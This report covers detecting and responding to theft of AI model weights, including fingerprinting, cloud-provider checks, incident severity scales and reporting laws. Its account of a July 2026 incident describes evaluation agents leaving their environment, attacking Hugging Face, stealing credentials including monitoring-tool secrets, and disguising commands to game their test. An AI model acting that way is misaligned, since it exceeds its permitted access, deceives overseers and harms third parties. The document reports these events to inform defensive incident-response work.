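Even after a true match, investigators still need to rule out that the suspect service is forwarding its customers' prompts to the developer's own API, which would be innocent or at least less serious than theft. If it is forwarding them, the ten questions will appear in the developer's logs at the time of the test.

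Planted answers have survived fine-tuning fairly well. Russinovich and colleagues report that heavy fine-tuning weakens the marks but that they persist in most cases. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) rebuilt the method and scored 0.70 to 0.90 on three marked models before any modification, and 0.00 on unmarked ones. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) plants its marks differently. Its marks still worked after quantisation, and most models kept them almost perfectly after fine-tuning.

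Pruning did more damage to the planted fingerprint in *EverTracer* (2025). The fingerprint's success rate fell below 30 percent under three of four pruning methods. A second measure, AUC, stayed above 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EverTracer* calls this a strong and reliable signal, which seems overstated for evidence of theft.

Most of these results come from the people who proposed the methods, and most concern models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Several tests also assume that the suspect is not trying to evade detection. *Stemma* (2026), which compares models through their text answers, explicitly excludes operators who detect or filter the test prompts, and Nikolić and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion. A negative result therefore does not clear a suspect. Planted questions also cannot identify a checkpoint stolen before the developer added them.

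Which tests are possible depends on where the copy turns up.

| Where the copy is | Who can examine it | Usable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Posted for download | Anyone | Hashes, weight fingerprints, watermarks, questions |
| Behind a public API | Any customer | Questions |
| On rented machines, for private use | The cloud provider, in part | Hashes of unencrypted files; account and usage records |
| On the thief's own hardware | Nobody outside | None, unless the thief publishes the model's output |

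### What a cloud provider could check

A provider could compare the hashes of uploaded files with a list of hashes from developers. Many storage services already compute checksums to catch transfer errors, so the extra work may be small, but both sides must agree on how to hash a file that arrives in pieces. The provider also needs a list of authorised accounts, because testers and business partners may hold legitimate copies. Developers may not want to share these lists, but there are ways to compare lists without revealing them.

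A thief can defeat this check by encrypting the weights before uploading them, because the provider then sees only the file's size and an unfamiliar hash. The thief can also rent machines with confidential computing, which hides stolen weights from the provider's staff just as it hides a developer's own.

For unencrypted files, a provider could in principle also compute weight fingerprints, but it would have to analyse the contents of customers' files. Contracts and privacy law restrict this, and customers who store trade secrets would object. Even after a match, the provider generally can't hand over a customer's files just because a developer asks for them. It can preserve its records and suspend the account under its terms of service while the developer seeks a court order.

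Providers can also watch how customers use their chips, although running a stolen model may not look unusual. A cybersecurity specialist told Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (*Signals in the Noise*, 2026) that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to 16 AI chips, and 72 or more for some designs. Many legitimate customers rent that many. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from external measurements such as power consumption. They were considering states trying to evade a treaty, which would try harder than most thieves to hide their activity. They add that identifying the activity could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which a provider normally lacks.

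Suppose 100,000 customers rent enough chips and one of them is running stolen weights. A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 1,000 innocent customers. Reporting them all to a developer or the government would expose many businesses for very little gain. If the flagged customers offer public services, the developer could put its ten questions to each of them, with about a 4 percent chance of a false match among 1,000, but it couldn't test private services this way.

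### Customer identification

Even when a cloud provider can't read a customer's files, knowing who rents the machine helps investigators connect accounts through names, payment details and addresses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could aid cyberattacks.

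The identification duty is based on an executive order from January 2021. The reporting duty drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By mid-2025 Commerce had not issued a final rule. A provider should treat both duties as proposals unless it finds a later final rule in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations.

Even if adopted as proposed, the rule would do little to reveal stolen weights directly. The reporting duty concerns training, so it might never apply to a thief who only runs a finished model. The identity checks would not cover US customers, and a capable group can rent through a front company. The records would be most useful once another clue, such as a server address from a government agency, had pointed to a particular account.

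### What open-source monitoring can add

People outside the developer and the cloud provider can search public sources such as model-sharing sites, code repositories, forums and internet address records. A June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues used 14 expert interviews to examine how well such searches could detect AI systems operating outside human control, and rated 12 observable traces. Some of these traces also apply to stolen models, which need machines to run on just as runaway systems do, although the study is not about theft.

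| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Use in finding stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium | May reveal posted files or exposed credentials |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | May point to an unfamiliar model worth questioning |
| Traffic to companies that run frontier models | Medium | High | Little, because the thief runs the model independently |
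| Unexpected connections or copies across infrastructure | Low; high with regulatory access | High | May reveal servers that hold or run a copy |

The ratings are the study's own working assessments, based on interviews and literature, and there is no confirmed case of a runaway system to test them against. The last column applies them to theft. The study estimates that a model running entirely on its operator's hardware leaves almost no traces visible from outside. A stolen model posted on a public site under a new name could also go unnoticed for some time among the many modified models already there. The study cites a count of 8,608 repositories of open models modified to weaken their safeguards, with 43.1 million downloads.

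Bollinger and colleagues expect weight theft to become less of a concern as AI systems get more of their ability from extra computing while they answer. This makes sense for a runaway agent that can use someone else's API. A thief with a private copy would need more chips to get the same performance, which might make the operation easier to notice.

One security engineer told interviewers that years of attempts to flag anomalous server behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that human-written signatures of known threats had worked better. This favours hash lists and planted questions over a general search for unusual customers.

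Cloud and API providers see patterns that they have no mandate to investigate, and the independent monitors who do have that mandate lack the data. To address this, Bollinger and colleagues propose a voluntary exchange modelled on the consortia through which financial firms share signs of fraud. Providers would pass on indicators of anomalous activity without exposing proprietary data. The researchers prefer incentives to compulsion because they think mandatory disclosure is unlikely to succeed in the current political climate.

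For stolen weights, developers would also have to contribute, because an unusual account is weak evidence of theft until someone can compare its files or answers with a known model. The fraud consortia took years of relationship-building to reach a useful size, according to the study. Banks also had a steady supply of fraud cases to learn from, while confirmed thefts of frontier weights are rare, so an exchange for weights would have far fewer chances to show its members that it is useful.

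## From an alert to an incident: establishing what happened and whom to tell first

A developer may first suspect a theft after an alert from its own detector, a match on a rented server or a call from another company. Somebody then has to decide within hours, on incomplete evidence, whether this is an incident, what to shut off and whom to call.

### The first hours

The response team preserves evidence first, because some of it disappears quickly. A running machine's memory may hold the intruder's tools and an unlocked encryption key, and restarting the machine erases both. Session tokens expire within hours, and a cloud provider may overwrite its network records within days. The team copies memory first, then disks, and finally any logs already stored in a protected account. It computes a hash of each copy and notes who made it and when, so it can later show that nobody altered the evidence.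 Meanwhile, it asks the cloud provider and the contractor to freeze their records.

Next, the team uses the storage and key logs to find which account opened which model, the inventory to find which copy it was, and the session code to trace the device. The team should also list everything else the account could reach, because the intruder may have taken an older checkpoint too. Calling the account's owner, on a number from the staff directory, will often settle whether somebody else is using the account, but the team has to delay the call if the owner is a suspect.

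Containment is hard to time because an intruder who notices the response may delete traces, speed up the transfer or switch to a second account that nobody has found. Responders therefore talk by phone or on a separate system, look for the intruder's other ways in, and then close them all at once.

However, data can keep leaving while the team watches. At 1 megabyte per second, 14.4 gigabytes would leave in four hours. That is 1.4 percent of an uncompressed 1-terabyte model, but 23 percent of the same model after 16-fold compression. At 100 megabytes per second, the whole compressed model would be copied out in about ten minutes, so the team has to cut the connection at once. In slower cases, the team can reduce the outbound rate to 10 kilobytes per second, which may look like a network fault to the intruder. Only 144 megabytes would then leave in four hours while the team finishes its search.

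The team then estimates how much data has left. In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, suppose responders stop the transfer after two days. At 2.3 megabytes per second, about 400 gigabytes have reached the rented server. That is 40 percent of the model if the thief sent the original files, but it could be the whole model if the thief compressed them first. Engineers routinely use more than the 2.5-fold compression needed to shrink a terabyte to 400 gigabytes. The sizes of the files in the staging area and the record of which ones the server downloaded may show how much of the model was taken. Until they do, the team should assume that the thief has a complete copy.

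Finally, the team decides how severe the case is and records the decision. Each log entry should give the time, the facts known then, the decision, who made it and the time of the next review. Regulators, insurers and courts may later ask when the company knew of the incident. One named person on each shift also needs authority to cut off outbound traffic at night without asking anyone.

### A severity scale for weights

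Many companies grade security incidents by the harm to their services and customers. A theft of weights may harm neither, so it needs its own criteria. One possible scale has five levels, and each level adds to the list of people to tell first.

| Level | Criterion | Typical evidence | First calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attempted access | Someone with no right to the weights tried to reach them and failed | Refused requests; a read of a decoy checkpoint | Security lead; the contractor, if the account is theirs |
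| 2. Read access | The intruder could read real weights, but none left approved systems | Reads with no matching job or approval | Cloud provider, to freeze records |
| 3. Partial copy | Some weights left, too few for a working model even after compression | Outbound volume well below the compressed size | Host of the receiving server; company leadership; lawyers |
| 4. Full copy | Enough left to rebuild the model, or the team cannot rule this out | Outbound volume above the compressed size | Police; the government's cyber agency |
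| 5. Copy in hostile hands | Someone outside the developer's control holds or runs a working copy | A posted file; a fingerprint match; correct answers to planted questions | Other developers; organisations that the model could help someone attack |

The last chance to recover the copy comes between levels 4 and 5. Weights on a rented server may still be recoverable if the company that owns the machine freezes it before the thief downloads them, so that company should be among the first the developer calls. The developer should not access the server on its own, because doing so without permission may break computer-crime law.

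A full copy of encrypted files is closer to level 2 while the key is safe, but it rises to level 4 once the key leaks. Urgency also depends on the model, so a level 3 case with a dangerous model may be more urgent than a level 4 case with an obsolete one.

The team should state its confidence separately from the level. On the Saturday of the invented case, level 3 is confirmed and level 4 is possible. The team should respond to the highest level it cannot rule out, but make clear in outside notices which level the evidence supports.

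### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that should have been closed. The agents took credentials, private datasets and code, but the companies' accounts describe no theft of frontier model weights. The case is still useful because the two companies each held half of the evidence.

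OpenAI had early signs of trouble, according to the technical report it published in August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

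On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood what the messages between agents meant.

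Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) says the weakness was in the response. The June alert supports that reading, because the detector worked and people traced the activity to its source but underestimated its severity.

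OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also plans to write down which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop a run. That plan deals more directly with what went wrong, because the June responders did have an alert.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The table shows what each company knew and did, with times in UTC.

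| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Had not connected its evaluations with an outside attack | Agents were inside parts of its production systems |
| 16 July | | Announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Did not yet know whose agents had attacked it |
| 19 July | Received an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity in its own systems; began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 | |
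| 20 July | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | Had already replaced two of those credentials |
| 21 July | Announced that its models were involved | |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security signals and connect related ones. No single signal was strong, and the company, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, describes the successful path as hidden among thousands of failed ones.

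By 17 July the two companies were in contact about the incident, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk, lists this first contact under 16 July. OpenAI's later written report dates it to 17 July and is probably the better source.

The two companies linked their investigations three days later, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found and learned that two were already out of use. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the agents' outside storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report is unclear about when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If Hugging Face had noticed it by 17 July, the companies could have linked their investigations that day by comparing a short list of addresses, before the agents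 moved deeper into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

Slow containment also made the incident worse that day. Responders began stopping the evaluations five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI then had to find every copy of the models involved. It had locked down their weights by 23 July, but even during this major response it had overlooked a little-used checkpoint from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

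### What the joined records revealed

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face matched its own platform logs with logs recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. It concluded from these records that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test.

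OpenAI's records suggested a somewhat different motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for the evaluator METR and with Redwood Research, analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In a weight theft, a wrong guess about the intruder's motive could send investigators to the wrong files.

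Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. Investigators should therefore check any record an intruder could have changed against one the intruder could not reach.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so the account of its internal alerts and decisions relies mainly on OpenAI's statements.

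More evidence surfaced after these reports. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how its outside researchers found more than 80,000 pieces of attack code on a public web service, starting on 11 September. They told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later. Hugging Face replied that the material duplicated what it already had and that the exposed credentials no longer worked, but it had not known about this collection. A forgotten staging copy of stolen weights could also be left in public, so the search should include every outside service the intruder used.

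### Early notice on weak evidence, or late notice on strong

Hugging Face published its notice three days after the last action it recovered. It said it did not yet know which model had driven the agents or whether the intrusion had affected customer data. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after finding the link but took another 36 days to publish its technical report. During that time, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, while OpenAI said it would publish once its review was complete.

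A company can do both, giving a short notice early and a full account later. The harder decision is how sure it must be before the first notice, and that depends on who will receive it. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, B the harm that a prompt warning would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a false warning. Warning is worthwhile if

p > C / (B + C)

A developer that suspects its weights are being stolen might be able to save them by calling the host of the receiving server. If the call would prevent 50 times as much harm as a needless call would cause, the developer should call once it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the suspicion is right. Publicly accusing a named company could do as much harm if the accusation is false as it would prevent if true, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why the developer should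 tell some parties before it is ready to tell everyone.

A public notice can warn the intruder, so the company should usually begin with private calls to the people who can stop the transfer. Each notice should separate what the company saw from what it inferred, and say when the next update will come. Some early statements will turn out to be wrong. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing an account is not a failure as long as the company dates the correction and makes it openly. The notice that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July includes updates dated 29 July and 26 August.

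### When the clock starts, and what lawyers change

Laws and contracts set deadlines for reporting an incident, but they count from different moments. Some count from "discovery", which is usually when somebody at the company first knows of the event, or under some rules when they should have known. Others count from "reasonable belief", when the facts would lead a sensible person to think that a reportable incident has happened. Others count from "determination", when the company itself reaches a conclusion, for example that the incident is serious enough to matter to investors.

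In the invented case, the same 72-hour limit could produce deadlines up to five days apart.

| Event | Clock it could start | 72 hours end |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 10:00: an analyst opens the alert about the copied terabyte | Discovery | Monday, 10:00 |
| Friday, 16:00: the engineer says that she copied nothing | Reasonable belief | Monday, 16:00 |
| Wednesday, 10:00: investigators conclude that the weights left | Determination | Saturday, 10:00 |

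When a reporting deadline runs from the point at which a company determines that an incident has occurred, the company has time to investigate but also a reason to delay its conclusion. Some rules therefore require the company to decide without unreasonable delay. Contracts between a developer and its cloud provider can avoid the problem by counting from when an incident is suspected.

When a reporting duty starts also depends on which event counts as the incident. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had compromised one of its servers, but did not find evidence linking them to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. A duty to report the first event would have started 15 days earlier than a duty to report the second. Some duties may not apply at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents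 covers models on the market, and the main model in this case was never on the market.

Lawyers also affect the timing. Companies often have outside lawyers hire the forensic investigators, as OpenAI did with the security firm CrowdStrike. In the United States, this can help keep the findings out of later lawsuits, because legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

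Legal privilege is easier to defend if few people have seen the findings. Lawyers may therefore ask investigators to report orally, postpone written drafts and get approval for every outside message. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its 2019 breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to dozens of employees and to several regulators. Rulings like this encourage lawyers to restrict circulation further, and a cloud provider may then wait days for a list of addresses that the investigators already have.

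The developer can reduce the delay by keeping two sets of documents. Security staff record times, accounts, addresses and file hashes as part of their ordinary work, and they may share this record under rules agreed in advance. Investigators hired through lawyers analyse fault and liability separately. Privilege does not generally cover the underlying facts, so the company gives up less legal protection by sharing them than by sharing the analysis. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on the day it found it, so hiring investigators through lawyers need not delay the first call.

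### The Medicare portal

A case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, moved much more slowly. The access took place in June and was discovered in August. The Australian government was notified on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the access. By comparison, Hugging Face learned the source of the attack on it nine days after the attack began.

The months alone are enough to identify two separate delays. Discovery took between 32 and 91 days, and telling the government took another 10 to 40. Better detection could have shortened only the first delay, because the second depended on people who already knew that something had happened. Even ten days is a long time for an affected organisation to wait when its own logs may be expiring.

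### Testing readiness

A developer can also use the staged thefts that measure its detection rate to test its response. The weights of an openly released model, stored under an internal name, make a good dummy checkpoint because their size and format are realistic and losing them does no harm. Two people outside the response team should know about the exercise so they can stop it before somebody shuts down a service or calls the police.

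The exercise should continue after the alert. Responders have to identify which copy of the weights and which account were involved, estimate how much data left, choose a severity level and reach the right people outside the company. If the cloud provider agrees, the developer can call the provider's security contact at two in the morning, ask for a freeze on a set of records, and check the next day whether the provider preserved them. A second exercise could assume that the intruder works for the provider, to test whether the developer knows whom else to call there.

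The July 2026 case provides some real figures for comparison.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | July 2026 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Intruder's first action | Someone examines an alert | Hugging Face: within five days of the attack's start |
| Time to containment | Alert | Intruder loses access | OpenAI, 19 July: 5 hours 34 minutes before it even began stopping the runs |
| Time to outside notice | Company finds that others are affected | They hear from it | OpenAI: the same day |
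| Time to find all copies | First lockdown | Last affected copy locked down | OpenAI: six days |

The time to outside notice starts only when the company realises that somebody else is affected, so a short time can be misleading. It is worth measuring from the first alert as well. From the first alert, OpenAI took 23 days to give outside notice (27 June to 20 July), although the attack on Hugging Face had not begun when that alert came.

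Response-time targets should depend on how fast the weights could leave. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default is a good rule for weights too, but an hour may be too long to wait. In that time, a thief sending 1 megabyte per second could take about 6 percent of a one-terabyte model compressed 16-fold. At 100 megabytes per second, they could send the whole compressed model nearly six times over. On a connection that fast, the outbound limit has to stop the transfer automatically.

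Exercises should also cover nights, weekends and the investigators' tools. After its weekend attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Hosted AI models had also refused to analyse the attack logs, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an openly released model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises others to have such a model ready.

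Four exercises a year are too few to show that a developer can reliably meet its target. Even if it succeeds every time, it can be 95 percent confident only that it would succeed at least 47 percent of the time (0.05^(1/4)). Shorter drills that test one step, such as reaching the provider's night contact, are easy enough to repeat every month.

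## Reports that the law requires

A developer that believes somebody has copied its weights may have to tell several authorities, each with its own form and deadline. Three American states require developers to report weight theft, but only once it has killed or injured someone. General rules on cybersecurity and listed companies don't mention weights, but some can require a report within a day.

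### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

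- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by a model that causes more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

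SB 53 therefore does not require a developer to report a weight theft in which nobody has been harmed. A lawyer could argue that the injury condition applies only to exfiltration, which would make unauthorised access always reportable. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, because a developer would then have to report an intruder who read the weights but not one who stole them without injuring anyone.

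The condition also weakens the law's emergency rule. A developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights doesn't become a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, so the rule can't require a warning before the first injury. Even then, the developer would have to learn that the stolen copy had played a part, and it can't see how the thief uses that copy.

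The fourth kind of event does not have to involve an injury. If a model deceived its developer in order to copy its own weights, the developer might have to report this at once, but it would not have to do so if a person stole the same file. The deception test could be hard to apply, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, and lawyers could argue about whether that evaluation was designed to provoke deception.

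SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines incidents more widely, also counting weight thefts that cause property damage or loss. The chapter protects employees responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, so the wider definition affects who is protected but not what the company must report.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same injury condition. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further, counting theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter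 deadline than California's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
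| Public-records requests | Report exempt | Report exempt | Report exempt |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

New York's deadline is ambiguous because the law joins its two starting points with "or" and does not say which one applies. A developer should count from the earlier one, which will usually be the point of reasonable belief.

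The Illinois act's section on incident reports appears to apply from 1 January 2027, because it gives no later date of its own. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the act's duties begin only in 2028, and the sections on safety frameworks and audits give that year.

Where the theft takes place makes little difference to the duty to report it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The developer's size matters more. All frontier developers have to report, but only "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

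A large developer also risks a fine if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework, which must cover the protection of unreleased weights. A theft of unreleased weights could be evidence that it didn't follow the framework, so its lawyers have a reason to advise against making a report that the law doesn't require.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover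 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials who receive the reports must protect trade secrets in them.

The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the large Western developers signed the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

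Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The Code defines this exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. Signatories would therefore have to report an intruder who only read the weights, even if nobody was hurt.

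The EU's Code of Practice may not require companies to report every theft of model weights, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists weight exfiltration among the serious incidents that they must report. The five-day limit applies if the involvement of the developer's model "led to" the breach, directly or indirectly, or if the developer reasonably suspects that it did. A thief who uses a stolen password takes the model, but the model has not led to the breach. The final report must also describe the model outputs that contributed to the incident, and an ordinary theft involves none.

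The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Theft of weights is not on the list, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own. The Act's *Recital 115*, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers model theft under cybersecurity protection. It covers incident reports separately, for cases where developing or using the model causes the incident.

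The strict legal argument therefore favours a narrow reading, but the mention of an "unauthorised actor" suggests that the Code's drafters wanted thefts to be reported. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. A signatory would be sensible to report within five days and reserve its position on whether it had to. The firm act legal says that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

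The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer can leave gaps if it marks them. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A theft of weights is hard to declare resolved, because nobody can prove that the thief has deleted every copy. The Code requires measures to repair the harm only "if possible", along with measures to assess and reduce the remaining risk. A developer could therefore close the case after changing its credentials, fixing the weakness and assessing what the stolen model can do, instead of sending 13 updates a year indefinitely.

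### Rules that never mention weights

NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which member states carry out through their own laws. CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, leaves most of the detail to a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is a disclosure that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires from listed companies.

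| | NIS2 | CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud, data-centre and managed IT services | Firms in critical-infrastructure sectors that exceed small-business size or meet sector criteria | Companies that file Form 8-K with the SEC |
| Trigger | "Significant" incident | "Substantial" cyber incident | Incident that the company judges material to investors |
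| Deadline | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Four business days after that judgement |
| Recipient | National cyber authority or response team | CISA | SEC and the public |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect commercial interests but may inform the public | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | None, though technical details may stay out |
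| Penalty | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important firms | Subpoena, then court action | SEC enforcement, no fixed amount |

AI development is not one of the sectors in NIS2, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud computing provider, because cloud services under the directive include hosted software. In that case, the developer would very likely have to report a theft of weights. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if, among other criteria, it has led or could lead to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. An incident is also significant if it has caused or could cause a direct loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Neither criterion requires an injury.

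CIRCIA imposes no reporting duty until a final rule takes effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and then aimed for May 2026. A company should check the Federal Register for a final rule and its effective date before deciding whether to file. Under the proposal, a company would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality in its systems, which fits a stolen checkpoint well. It is unclear whether a given developer belongs to a covered sector. The information technology criteria, for example, include firms that supply software or services to the federal government.

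Item 1.05 applies to listed developers and to listed parent companies such as Alphabet and Meta. It covers the systems a company uses as well as those it owns. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Losing an unreleased flagship model could meet this test, though losing an old checkpoint may not. The company must make this judgement without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

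### One stolen checkpoint under every regime

Suppose an American developer with revenue above $500 million has signed the Code of Practice and sells its models in Europe. In March 2027, thieves use an engineer's stolen credentials to copy a checkpoint of a released model from the developer's European cloud region, and nobody is hurt.

The timing follows the invented case of the contractor's engineer. By 16:00 on Friday 5 March, the company reasonably believes that someone has stolen the checkpoint. On Wednesday 10 March, investigators confirm the theft and executives judge it material.

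| Recipient | Must the developer report? | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No, because nobody died or was injured | None |
| EU AI Office | Disputed; prudent under the Code | Wednesday 10 March |
| National cyber authority (NIS2) | Only if the developer counts as a cloud provider or falls under another listed sector | Saturday 16:00, Monday 16:00 and 8 April |
| Data protection authority | Only if the theft exposed personal data and puts people at risk | Monday 16:00 |
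| CISA | Only if a final CIRCIA rule is in force and covers the developer | Monday 16:00 |
| SEC and investors | Only if the company has to file Form 8-K | Tuesday 16 March |

The data protection row comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also sets a 72-hour limit. The regulation would matter if the same credentials opened customer records, or if someone could extract personal data from the stolen model.

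A publicly listed developer that meets every condition would make five filings to four authorities by Wednesday and a public filing the following Tuesday. A private developer outside NIS2 and CIRCIA that lost no personal data would have one possible duty, under the Code, and could dispute that duty. The same theft can therefore lead to six reports or none. In either case, the three states whose laws mention model weights would receive no report.

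If the stolen copy later helped to injure someone, Illinois would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having reason to believe this had happened. New York would require one at least as quickly, and California would allow 15 days. The developer should therefore keep its records of a harmless theft ready for use. The Code already requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years.

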